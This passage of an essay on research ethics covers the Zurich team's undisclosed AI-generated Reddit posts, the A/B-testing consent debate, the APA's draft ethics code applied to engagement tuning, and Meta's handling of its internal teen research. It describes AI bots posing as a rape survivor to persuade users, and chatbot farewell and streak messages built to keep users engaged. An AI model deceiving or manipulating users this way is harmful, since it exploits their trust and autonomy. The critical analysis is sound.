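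In Zurich such advice is not binding, and the university said the researchers were responsible for the project. An American IRB can refuse approval, and a university that follows the Common Rule must then stop the study. The moderators added that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its original proposal to personalized ones without going back to the committee. So the committee had never assessed the profiling, even though the draft said the committee had approved the study.

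The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025 and admitted breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, with no unwitting participants. A downloaded archive cannot show whether a particular author would have changed her mind, so the two designs answer slightly different questions, but that difference does not justify deceiving people about rape.

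The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. After the case became public, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against both the university and the researchers. Its chief lawyer called their conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that Reddit improved its tools for detecting similar activity.

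It then became harder to establish who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students worked on the study while it ran. If so, it is hard to see what a formal warning could achieve, unless it went to somebody else. Outsiders cannot check who received it, because the university has withheld the researchers' names and department, citing privacy. The canton's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo asked, partly because she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers apologized and said they feared reprisals if they were named. That fear is understandable, but their anonymity also means that no professional body could hear a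 complaint about them.

### The dispute over A/B tests

In all three cases, critics objected that the people affected had never agreed. The ethicist Michelle Meyer gave the best-known reply for the Facebook experiment in July 2014, with the backing of other ethicists. She argued that Facebook's algorithm already chose what people saw, and that the company could have made everyone's feed more cheerful or gloomier without asking them. If a company may give either version A or version B to everyone, it is odd to object when it gives each to half of its users and compares them. Nobody in the test gets anything worse than the company could have imposed on everyone, and the test shows which version is better.

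Meyer and colleagues later tested whether people reason this way. In surveys published in 2019, they described a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on doctors' badges or hang them on posters. Most people found either plan acceptable, but many objected when the director tried badges for some patients and posters for others to see which saved more lives. The same pattern appeared with other topics and among professionals who knew the field. Meyer thinks people object partly because they assume an expert already knows the answer, so a test looks like gambling with someone's care.

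Robert Mislavsky and two colleagues reported in 2020 that people judged a corporate experiment about as harshly as its worst option. If that is right, people object to the Facebook study because the company hid their friends' good news, not because they dislike experiments as such. Meyer's team responded with further surveys in which people disapproved of a test but approved of both options, so the disagreement is not settled.

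Neither side's findings change the fact that Meyer's argument works only where each option would be acceptable on its own. The Zurich study fails this condition because posting as an invented rape survivor on r/ChangeMyView is unacceptable with or without a control group. The argument does not apply to Kogan's data collection, which had no second option to compare. The Facebook case is a closer call. Users put up with a feed that an algorithm ranks, but many would object to one that hid up to 90 percent of their friends' happy posts for a week, and more would object if they knew why.

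Suppose a psychologist's manager wants to test two chatbot replies to users who say goodbye: a kind farewell and "I want to say one more thing." The manager could borrow Meyer's argument that the company might lawfully use either. The psychologist should answer that the second reply is manipulation whether a thousand users receive it or all of them do, and that randomization neither worsens nor excuses it. If she would not defend the reply as a permanent feature, she should not help test it on unsuspecting users.

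The hospital example also differs from most engagement tests because the director and the patients share a goal. Both want fewer infections, so the patients benefit from what the director learns. A company that measures session length learns how to keep people using its product longer, and it will use that knowledge on the same users who helped produce it. Consent matters more when the experimenter's interests differ from the subject's, and Meyer's argument is weakest in those cases.

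Asking for consent before every test is unworkable, and users would click through the requests as they do with cookie notices. But a company could ask users once, in plain words, whether they are willing to take part in experiments on the chatbot's tone and on their mood, and leave out anyone who says no. It could also exclude all users who have mentioned self-harm or a recent death. People who opt out may differ from those who stay, so the results would be a little less accurate, which seems acceptable.

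Telling people afterwards is even easier. The APA code requires psychologists who deceive research participants to explain the deception no later than the end of data collection. A companion-app company could send each user in the farewell test a short message saying that its chatbot had spent two weeks trying out ways to keep them in the conversation, and what the company had learned. If the manager says the company could never send such a message, the psychologist has a good reason to refuse to run the test.

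## The 2018 letter on children's screen use and the rewriting of the psychologists' code

In August 2018 a group of psychologists asked the APA to act against colleagues who helped technology companies hold children's attention. They objected to persuasive design, which uses knowledge of psychology to build products that change what people do. The APA began rewriting its ethics code the same year. The resulting draft contains the association's first standard on developing artificial intelligence and several clauses that could apply to engagement tuning.

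The psychologists Richard Freed and Meghan Owenz wrote the letter and sent it to the APA's president, Jessica Henderson Daniel, on 8 August, the day before the association's annual convention. The Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood, an advocacy group, organized the effort. More than 50 psychologists signed, according to the group's press release, *Advocates ask American Psychological Association to condemn tactics used to hook kids* (2018). They included Jean Twenge, who studies generational change, and Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The original list of 60 names also included a few people from other fields, such as the owner of a Montessori school.

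Many more signed later. One was Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who developed the concept of flow, the absorption people feel in a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. Game designers often use the concept. Several signatories had written books about excessive screen use or ran clinics that treated it, so they had both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

### What the letter accused psychologists of

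Freed and Owenz wrote that psychologists and other researchers at social media and game companies were using hidden techniques to make children overuse their products. Preteens and teenagers are especially sensitive to peer acceptance and rejection, and the letter accused social media companies of exploiting this to keep them online. It accused game companies of exploiting boys' drive to become competent. Their games give rewards on an intermittent schedule, unpredictably instead of after every success, which convinces boys they are mastering something important.

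The letter put American teenagers' entertainment screen time at 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. The average was 8 hours and 7 minutes in lower-income families and 5 hours and 42 minutes in richer ones. The signatories linked heavy use to depression and suicide-related behavior in girls, and to poor school results in boys. They accepted that psychologists also help make good products for children, and aimed their criticism mainly at entertainment.

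The letter made three requests of the APA:

- call on psychologists and technology companies to disclose their use of persuasion techniques, especially in products for children;
- publicly condemn psychologists' role in designing persuasive technologies that increase children's screen time;
- teach parents, schools and child advocates about these techniques and about the harms of overuse.

The signatories did not ask the APA to write a new standard or investigate anyone. They named no psychologist who had designed such a product, so the Ethics Committee had nobody to investigate.

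### Weak evidence and unenforceable principles

Most of the letter's evidence was correlational. Twenge's research had found more depression among girls who spent more time on screens, but unhappiness may also lead girls to use their phones more. The letter mentioned that women received 56 percent of college admissions and suggested that gaming was holding boys back. Women had outnumbered men in American colleges since around 1980, long before online games, so gaming cannot be the main explanation for the gap.

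In January 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents surveyed. Twenge and others replied that averaging across all kinds of screen use and both sexes hides a stronger link between social media and poor mental health in girls. A small average effect doesn't settle the ethical question, because a few children may still be badly affected.

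Experiments offer better evidence of cause. In a study of 143 students published in late 2018, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked some of the students to limit their use of three social media apps to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, these students reported less loneliness and depression than the others. This supports part of the signatories' case, but the participants were college students, not children, and those who cut down knew they were doing so.

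Even good evidence that screens harm children would not show how much of the harm came from psychologists' work. A child may play a game for four hours because its rewards are unpredictable, or because it is a good game and her friends are playing. Separating these causes would require varying one technique at a time, as De Freitas and colleagues later did with companion apps' replies to users' goodbyes. The letter's signatories had no comparable test of a children's product.

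Their ethical case was also weak because every phrase they quoted from the APA code came from its General Principles, which the APA cannot enforce. "Take care to do no harm" comes from Principle A. The call for "accuracy, honesty, and truthfulness" and the ban on "subterfuge" come from Principle C, on integrity. The phrase about people whose vulnerabilities "impair autonomous decision making" comes from Principle E, on respect for people's rights. They introduced their case as a matter of "Principles and Standards" but did not quote any standard.

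The signatories could have cited standard 3.04, on avoiding harm, but they would have had to show that a child playing a game is someone with whom the psychologist works. They also complained that companies changed children's behavior without parents' consent. Standard 3.10 requires permission from a parent or guardian when a psychologist treats or studies a child, but this doesn't cover designing a game unless the company's tests on players count as research. The principles therefore fit the complaint better, although they are not enforceable.

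Disclosure, the first request, would help against some techniques more than others. A child who learns that a "friend is waiting" alert was automatic may ignore the next one. Disclosure would do less against unpredictable rewards. Slot-machine players know that the payouts are random and the odds are against them, and many keep playing. A notice in a game's settings is even less likely to protect a 12-year-old.

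### The replies from designers and the APA

B. J. Fogg, who founded Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998, was the best-known target of the wider criticism. Both before and after the letter, he defended himself by saying he had studied persuasive technology partly to warn people about it. His 2003 book on the subject has a chapter on ethics. In 2016 he told the magazine 1843 that he wondered whether some of his former students wanted to improve the world or just make money.

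The defense is partly fair, because a teacher does not control what students do with a theory, but Fogg also taught its commercial use. In 2007, students in one of his Stanford classes built Facebook apps that gained about 16 million users in ten weeks, and some of them later made careers in the industry. Whatever his responsibility, the APA could probably have done little about it, because Fogg's doctorate is in communication and he is not a licensed psychologist.

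Psychologists in the games industry objected to how their work was portrayed. Celia Hodent, a psychologist, directed user experience at Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, until 2017. In a 2019 essay on the ethics of video games, she argued that talk of hacking children's brains went well beyond the science, and that most user research is meant to make games understandable and enjoyable. But she also wanted the industry to adopt ethical rules and give up "dark patterns," design tricks that work against the player's interests. Her complaint is narrower than the letter's and easier to turn into a rule. A rule against increasing children's screen time would prohibit a psychologist from making a game's instructions clearer, since more children would then keep playing.

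The APA had no policy on persuasive technology in 2018, and it never issued the condemnation that the signatories wanted.

### What the APA did afterwards

The APA addressed the issue several years later, mainly through health advisories, which offer research-based advice but are not binding. In its May 2023 advisory on adolescents' social media use, the APA described such use as neither inherently good nor bad for young people and recommended that platforms adapt features such as like buttons and endless scrolling to young users' stage of development. A follow-up in April 2024 gave more detail on young people's sensitivity to social feedback and weaker impulse control. By then the APA had accepted much of the letter's account of why children are vulnerable, but it addressed its recommendations to companies, parents and lawmakers.

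Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, took a similar approach to AI. In a November 2023 statement to the Senate, he argued that an understanding of human psychology should be central to decisions about AI. He presented psychologists as able to help solve the technology's problems, but did not address the possibility that some of them were contributing to those problems. In August 2024 the APA's council adopted a policy statement that encouraged psychologists to help shape AI.

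In 2025 the APA became more critical of AI products. It urged the FTC to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. Its June advisory on AI and adolescents asked developers to protect young users from exploitation, manipulation and the loss of real relationships. In September Mitch Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology strategy, testified at a Senate hearing on harm from AI chatbots, alongside parents whose children had died by suicide after using them. He told senators that chatbots exploit teenagers' sensitivity to positive feedback and their difficulty in logging off. A November advisory warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of professional care.

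That June, the APA also published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists who use it with patients. The guidance helps a therapist decide whether to let software write her session notes, but it offers little to a psychologist deciding whether to write a chatbot's farewells. None of these documents sets out what a psychologist employed by a company should refuse to do, or recommends that she disclose her part in designing a product. The APA had met the letter's request for public education, but not the other two.

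### No known sanctions for persuasive design

No licensing board or professional association is publicly known to have sanctioned a psychologist for persuasive design. There may still have been cases, because boards rarely publicize complaints they dismiss and the APA's list of expelled members is not public. A board could also have disciplined someone under a broad heading, such as unprofessional conduct, that would not reveal the case was about an app.

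The lack of known cases is unsurprising. To complain, a parent would need a psychologist's name, which companies do not put on their products. She would then have to persuade a board that designing the product was the practice of psychology. New York's regulator declined to apply that term even to a psychologist's work at Guantánamo. She would also have to show that the psychologist's own contribution had harmed her child.

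Regulators have had more success against companies. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to refund $245 million to settle FTC charges that dark patterns in Fortnite had led players, including children, into unwanted purchases. The settlement bound the company, and the FTC did not accuse any individual designer. The FTC's order against the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan did bind him personally, but it concerned false statements about data, not persuasive design.

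### Eight years of revision

The APA last rewrote its whole code in 2002. The 2010 and 2017 amendments changed only a few standards, mostly in response to the dispute over interrogation. In 2018 the APA asked a new Ethics Code Task Force for a transformed code that would remain "a leading practical resource," according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. A California liaison to the task force said in 2021 that it was about halfway through its work, but the work took longer than that estimate implied.

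The APA published a full draft of its revised ethics code in December 2024 and invited comments for 90 days. The comment period closed on 19 March 2025, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology. The Ethics Code Task Force (2025) reported more than 2,650 comments and submissions from 66 groups. It expected to finish reviewing them in late 2025 or early 2026 and then release another draft.

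That draft is late. In the program for its August 2026 convention, the American Psychological Association (APA)'s *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session in which task force members would explain the "current draft" and the previous year's comments. The session was on 6 August, the day OpenAI announced its joint work with the APA on young people's mental health. In the fall, the only open call on *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* (2026) was for a resolution on child maltreatment, with comments due by 6 November. By early December the APA had announced neither a second public draft nor a council vote, so the old code still applied.

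### The draft clauses that would reach engagement tuning

The American Psychological Association's draft has eight principles and ten sections of standards. As before, only the standards are enforceable. The clauses below bear most directly on a psychologist who tunes a product.

| Clause | Enforceable? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of Justice and Social Justice, on new technologies | No | Reasonable efforts to prevent or correct unjust uses of technologies such as conversational AI, and to keep any technology a psychologist helps create in line with the code's principles |
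| 2.01(a), benefit and harm | Yes | Reasonable efforts to maximize benefits and avoid or minimize harm to clients, recipients of services and others with whom psychologists work |
| 2.01(b), negative outcomes | Yes, but mainly a defense | Sound judgment in decisions that turn out badly for some people; such decisions "do not constitute harm" |
| 2.02(b), competing interests | Yes | Disclosure, "when appropriate," of salary, fees and other support that create competing interests |
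| 2.09, organizational demands | Yes | Telling the organization about a conflict with the code and attempting to resolve it |
| 3.07(a), accountability to the public | Yes | Assessing a decision's negative impact on "the relevant communities involved" and taking reasonable steps to minimize it |
| 6.02(d), development and use of AI | Yes | Reasonable efforts to establish or review evidence that an AI is valid for its intended use, and to identify its limitations |
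| 6.05(h), manipulative platforms | Yes | Avoiding platforms that target groups for "biased and unfair manipulation," and trying to intervene when others use one's work for this |
| 7.01, approval of research | Yes | Approval from an institution or oversight body before research; independent researchers follow comparable approved protocols |

A version of the farewell case with a teenage user can show what these clauses would change. Suppose a companion app counts how many days in a row each user has chatted. A psychologist at the company writes the message that a 14-year-old receives when she has not opened the app by evening: "Don't throw away our 40 days!" The company measures how many users come back before midnight.

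The technology principle is the draft's most direct statement about building chatbots. It names conversational AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and it covers technologies that psychologists "help create." However, it appears under justice, and its first sentence concerns unjust effects on individuals or groups. A message that pressures every teenager equally is not obviously unjust in that sense. The second sentence is broader because it brings in all the code's principles. Under one of these, nonmaleficence, psychologists should avoid means that "inappropriately diminish or deny" people's autonomy, which describes the message about the 40 days quite well. Under the same principle, they should also not misuse scientific knowledge to harm people, and this is not limited to people they work with.

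Neither passage could support a complaint. If this draft had existed in 2018, Freed and Owenz would have had much better passages to quote in their letter, but they would still have been quoting principles. Knapp and colleagues' argument that standards should follow from principles applies strongly here, since the draft has no corresponding standard.

The draft's Standard 2.01(a), on harm, would replace the current 3.04(a) and add a duty to maximize benefits. It keeps the phrase "others with whom they work," so it is unclear whether it covers users the psychologist never meets. But the draft also protects "recipients," defined as people who receive psychological services without contracting for them, such as minors. The company would then be a "third-party client," which contracts for the services but does not receive them, and the 14-year-old could be a recipient.

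Whether she is one depends on whether the message is a psychological service. The draft defines these as services that psychologists "offer to the public," including individuals, groups and organizations. The psychologist could reply that her services are offered to one company, which offers the app to the public. The draft would give a board more guidance than it has now, but no clear answer.

The definition of harm may then defeat the complaint. Standard 2.01(b) says that decisions with bad results for some people are not harm. This sensibly protects a psychologist who finds a parent unfit for custody or a pilot unfit to fly, which hurts that person's interests but isn't wrong. As written, though, the exception covers every kind of decision. If the streak message makes thousands of teenagers lose an hour of sleep, the psychologist could call that the negative outcome of a product decision.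 The principle of nonmaleficence makes this defense easier by defining harm as an "act of maltreatment," a phrase that doesn't fit a notification well. Limiting 2.01(b) to assessments and similar evaluations would solve most of the problem.

Standard 3.07(a) avoids that difficulty because it refers to "negative impact" rather than harm. It would also require the psychologist to assess the impact, which the current standard on misuse of work does not. This is the closest the draft comes to a duty toward people who are affected by a psychologist's work but are not her clients.

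The standard's weak point is the phrase "relevant communities," which the draft does not define. Companion-app users who share a forum might count as a community, but it is less clear that scattered teenagers who use the same app do. The rest of the standard is about keeping promises to communities and reporting findings back to them, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of research in a neighborhood or with an Indigenous group. A sentence saying that a product's users count as an affected community would remove the doubt.

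The draft also changes two standards that were not obviously written with technology in mind. The current rule on exploitation protects only people over whom the psychologist has authority, while draft standard 2.04 protects all "those with whom they work" and mentions community members. Draft standard 3.05 restricts uninvited solicitation of people vulnerable to undue influence, and is no longer limited to solicitation in person. It might apply to a chatbot that urges a grieving user to buy a subscription, although a psychologist could say that the business was her employer's and not her own.

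Standard 6.02(d) clearly covers psychologists who develop AI, so the psychologist could not argue that it was written for therapists. The evidence it requires depends on the "intended use." The number of users who return before midnight would be excellent evidence of validity if the purpose of the message is to bring users back, but if the app's purpose is to relieve loneliness, she would need evidence that it does. The standard does not specify who decides the intended use, or what she must do after identifying a limitation, such as a bad effect on anxious teenagers, although 3.07(a) might then require her to act.

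Standard 6.05(h) addresses manipulation, which worried the 2018 signatories, but its first sentence concerns psychologists who use platforms rather than those who build them. That sentence would most naturally apply to a therapist choosing where to advertise. Boards would probably read it loosely, because a strict reading might keep her off most large social networks.

The second sentence fits the case better. If the psychologist wrote a gentle reminder and the company used it to target lonely teenagers, she would have to make reasonable efforts to intervene. But the rule covers only manipulation that is biased, unfair and aimed at a group, so an equally manipulative message sent to every user might fall outside it. The standard also doesn't address her own manipulation, perhaps because the drafters assumed that other standards covered it.

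Under 2.02(b), a psychologist who praised the app in an interview would probably have to mention her salary. So would one who helped write a professional guideline on chatbots while consulting for a company that makes them. The words "when appropriate" leave the timing and the audience open, and nothing suggests that teenagers would learn who wrote the message about their 40 days. Freed and Owenz wanted disclosure of techniques, but this clause covers only money and other support.

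Standard 2.09 would replace the current 1.03, the rule on employers' demands that the APA strengthened in 2010. It keeps the clause against violating human rights but requires psychologists to "attempt" a resolution instead of taking "reasonable steps" toward one. The change may be accidental, since the neighboring standard on conflicts with the law still requires "reasonable efforts," but the psychologist could argue that one email to her manager was an attempt. The draft still does not explain what she should do when the manager says no.

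The current code requires approval for a research study only when an institution requires it. Draft standard 7.01 drops that condition, and its last sentence covers psychologists who do research independently of any institution or funder. Under the draft, a psychologist in Kogan's position could no longer avoid the rules by moving a study from a university to his own company. Draft standard 7.02(e) would also forbid psychologists to use data "collected unethically," a term that seems to fit the profiles of people who had never heard of Kogan's survey.

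A company could still run a test without outside review, because the employer may count as "the appropriate institution," in which case a manager's signature would be enough. The draft also describes research as new knowledge that may be generalizable and "is disseminated through professional publication and other outlets." By that description, the test of the streak message is not research if the company keeps the results to itself.

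The draft may also leave users less informed in one respect. Current standard 3.11 arguably entitles people directly affected by a service to information about it. The draft's 4.01(b) gives that information to clients, patients and third-party clients. Under this clause, the company would learn the message's purpose, but no one would have to tell the 14-year-old.

### Counselors and Australian psychologists

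American counselors are revising their code at the same time, and much faster. The American Counseling Association (ACA) opened its draft for comment in early 2026. In a notice to counselors, *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), PCA complained that only 80 people had engaged with the draft by the ACA's conference. The ACA has since taken the draft offline while it prepares a final version for publication in fall 2026. No announcement of its adoption had appeared by early December.

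The American Counseling Association's draft covers AI in its section on telehealth and technology, which would have counselors tell clients about uses of AI in remote sessions, especially when AI settings are active. That duty applies only to clients, so it would not protect the users of a chatbot whose replies a counselor had helped to write.

The counselors also chose to put details about AI into separate guidelines that their association can change quickly. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics*, from the body that certifies counselors, explains that this is meant to give them timelier guidance while keeping the code itself stable. The approach seems sensible, given that the APA's process has taken eight years. The risk is that the guidelines will be only advice, like the APA's, which its draft describes as useful but unenforceable references. A guideline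 on engagement tuning could still matter if boards used it as evidence of what a reasonable psychologist would do.

The Psychology Board of Australia has regulated psychologists since 2010, according to IAAP. It applied the Australian Psychological Society's code until December 2025 and now applies its own. The board's registration rules define practice as any role in which a person uses their skills and knowledge as a psychologist, including management and advisory roles. An Australian psychologist who wrote the streak message would therefore find it harder than an American to argue that she was only doing product work. The definition ends with roles that affect the delivery of services in the profession, so she could still argue that an app selling companionship provides no psychological service. An unregistered designer could write the same message without answering to the board.

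## Meta's in-house researchers and the disputed handling of their findings

The psychologists who wrote to the APA in 2018 relied on outside studies of children's screen use, because technology companies kept most of their own research private. Some of that research reached the public in September 2021, when *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal presentations about teenagers. Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied the presentations before she left Facebook, which owns Instagram. The company renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

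Many of the researchers behind the presentations had backgrounds in psychology. Their job was to find out where Instagram hurt its users so that colleagues could fix the problems. Critics of persuasive design would presumably want companies' behavioral scientists to do this kind of work, so what happened to the researchers' findings matters.

### What the slides said about teenagers

The most quoted slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from a Facebook (2019) survey of Instagram users in six countries, which covered 22 difficult experiences, such as loneliness or a poor body image. Each person said which of six randomly chosen experiences they had gone through in the past month. The researchers then picked one problem the person had reported and asked whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no effect.

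"One in three" refers only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Fewer than 150 girls answered the question, so even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been at least seven percentage points either way.

Other slides came from Facebook's (2019) study, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive." Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) reviewed the slides as outside academics in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*. They reported that 1,221 Americans and 1,282 Britons answered an online survey, and that 40 teenagers joined two-hour focus groups in London and Los Angeles.

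The claim that teenagers "blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" came from 40 teenagers whom the researchers had recruited because they were already struggling. Meta's slide called their reaction "unprompted," but the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The moderators may have asked it only after the teenagers had raised the subject.

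According to one slide that Wells and colleagues reported on, 6 percent of American and 13 percent of British teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook later said these percentages were inflated because the researchers had left out teenagers who reported no problems or whose problems had not started on Instagram. By its count, 16 respondents, or about 1 percent of everyone surveyed, had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

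That correction is fair, but the finding still matters. The sample was not random, so nobody can apply its rate to all teenagers. But about 22 million American teenagers logged on to Instagram each day, and even a tenth of the survey's rate would mean about 14,000 of them.

### Facebook's objection and the researchers' anger

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied within two weeks in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of 12 issues, more girls struggling with the issue said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Body image was the exception, but even there, 22 percent of the girls said Instagram had made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it had made no difference. Raychoudhury added that the research measured teenagers' perceptions and could not show what had caused their problems.

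Raychoudhury was right that the survey could not establish causation, and Fitton and colleagues also found clear limitations in the slides. But Facebook discounted teenagers' opinions as evidence that Instagram harmed them while relying on those opinions to claim that it helped them with loneliness and anxiety, which is also a causal claim.

Facebook also released the slides, with notes on almost every one. It called some headlines "myopic" and said some conclusions might be "researcher speculation." Its researchers were furious in private, according to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for six school districts suing Meta and other companies. One of them wrote, "they're absolutely throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent." Another accepted that the company had to dispute the causal claim in public,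 but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences.

These researchers had reason to object to how both the newspaper and their employer interpreted their work. As employees, they could hardly dispute either interpretation in public. Some got the chance only years later, when lawyers questioned them under oath.

A test of hiding "likes" raises a plainer question of honesty. Facebook's researchers told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in 2020 that the change had not improved overall well-being. Executives still recommended it, arguing that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. The company made hidden likes an option in May 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, acknowledged publicly that the feature had changed little about how people felt, so the company did not misreport the result. But it tried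 to improve its image with a safety feature that its own scientists had found ineffective.

### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

The surveys recorded only what teenagers believed. Late in 2019, Facebook's researchers designed an experiment, Project Mercury, to test cause and effect. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from the school districts' brief, which presents one side's selection of quotations.

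The researchers planned to choose people at random, ask them to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The survey company Nielsen would help. The researchers would combine questionnaires with records of what people did on the apps and on their phones. They thought the design was "much higher quality" than earlier studies.

In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. The plaintiffs' account doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Meta then ended the project. The plaintiffs say it did so because it disliked the result, and they cite employees who doubted the official reason.

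Internally, Meta attributed participants' answers to the "existing media narrative around the company." Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, asked whether that could really account for the whole effect. A staff member wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison." Another feared that leaving a bad result unpublished would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

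Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes." According to Fast Company, he blamed "expectation effects," in which people's beliefs about a treatment change how they feel.

This is a serious objection, because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who had read for years that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. But the researchers could have asked participants what they expected and checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. Such a flaw is normally a reason to run a better study, and Meta has not said why it didn't run one.

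The pilot's result was also unsurprising, because economists led by Hunt Allcott had published a larger experiment in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being. Their result makes the pilot more believable, and it means that Meta's silence did not keep the basic finding from the public.

Meta's answers to Congress are harder to defend. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and they asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" both times. The company held usage records and surveyed teenagers, so it could have checked for a correlation. Meta could argue that Project Mercury did not focus on teenage girls, but the senators had asked what the company was able to determine.

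### Two researchers' testimony about virtual reality

Haugen testified to Congress in October 2021. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had responded to her leak by tightening its control over research. Jason Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. Cayce Savage, who has a graduate degree in experimental psychology, worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, where users meet strangers as moving, talking figures.

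Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a company lawyer's approval at every stage of their work. He described controls that ran from the first plan to the final report:

- Before a study, Meta restricted the topics, the questions and the methods.
- During a study, it watched for risky findings and could order the researchers to stop. It also had outside contractors keep reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.
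- Afterwards, it softened or deleted findings, destroyed recordings and notes, and limited who could see the results.

In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44 percent of virtual-reality users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes a lot of ordinary unpleasantness, such as rudeness, which 39 percent reported. More seriously, 23 percent of women reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9 percent of men. Sattizahn said Meta told him to describe the harms as common across the industry, although his data showed that they occurred on Meta's own product. Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from later studies because the answers would be too "risky" to have.

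Sattizahn also said that Meta ordered him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos while using its headsets. PBS (2025) summarized a Washington Post report on one interview in Germany, in which a teenage boy described strangers sexually propositioning him and a younger sibling. According to Sattizahn, his supervisor had the recording deleted, and the final report left out the boy's account.

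Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, gave a similar account. She said a lawyer decided which research she could do and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She said Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering, and she felt she would risk her job by pressing the point, so she could not tell the senators what share of children had been harmed.

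Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, Fox News reported. A spokesperson said Meta had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being.

That answer doesn't contradict most of the testimony, because a company can approve 180 studies and still remove the most revealing questions from some of them. Meta may have had a lawful reason to delete some material, since privacy laws restrict the collection of children's data without a parent's consent. But those laws would not have prevented Sattizahn from reporting, without identifying anyone, that children had described sexual approaches. The documents behind the testimony might show whether privacy law was the main reason for the deletions, but outsiders have seen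 only some of them.

### The trials of 2026

Courts soon tested some of these internal documents. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman known as KGM, in the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. KGM began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and later suffered from depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

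The jury awarded her $6 million, $4.2 million of it from Meta. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed on 7 July, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube is also challenging the verdict, according to So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026). In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a suit by the state. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

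Two federal cases also moved forward in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court refused to end a Kentucky school district's suit against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat without a trial, and on 29 June 2026 it did the same in a case that 29 state attorneys general had brought against Meta. The court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) means that the two sides' evidence conflicts enough to require a trial, not that Meta deceived anyone.

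*Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026) describes the Los Angeles evidence to a Senate subcommittee. Lanier was one of KGM's lawyers, so she presented it in the light most favorable to her client. The table lists some of the internal material lawyers used in that trial and in the attorneys general's case.

| Internal material | What it contained | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Meta diagram, undated | A loop in which social media use worsens mental health and poor mental health increases unhealthy use | Los Angeles |
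| Meta report on teenagers' control over their use, 2024 | No link between parents' supervision and teenagers' feelings of control | Los Angeles |
| Meta review of its work on young users, 2018 | Advice to "bring them in as tweens" | Los Angeles |
| Google presentation by Tristan Harris, its design ethicist, 2015 | A comparison of unpredictable rewards with slot machines | Los Angeles |
| Meta staff chat | "IG is a drug" | Both |
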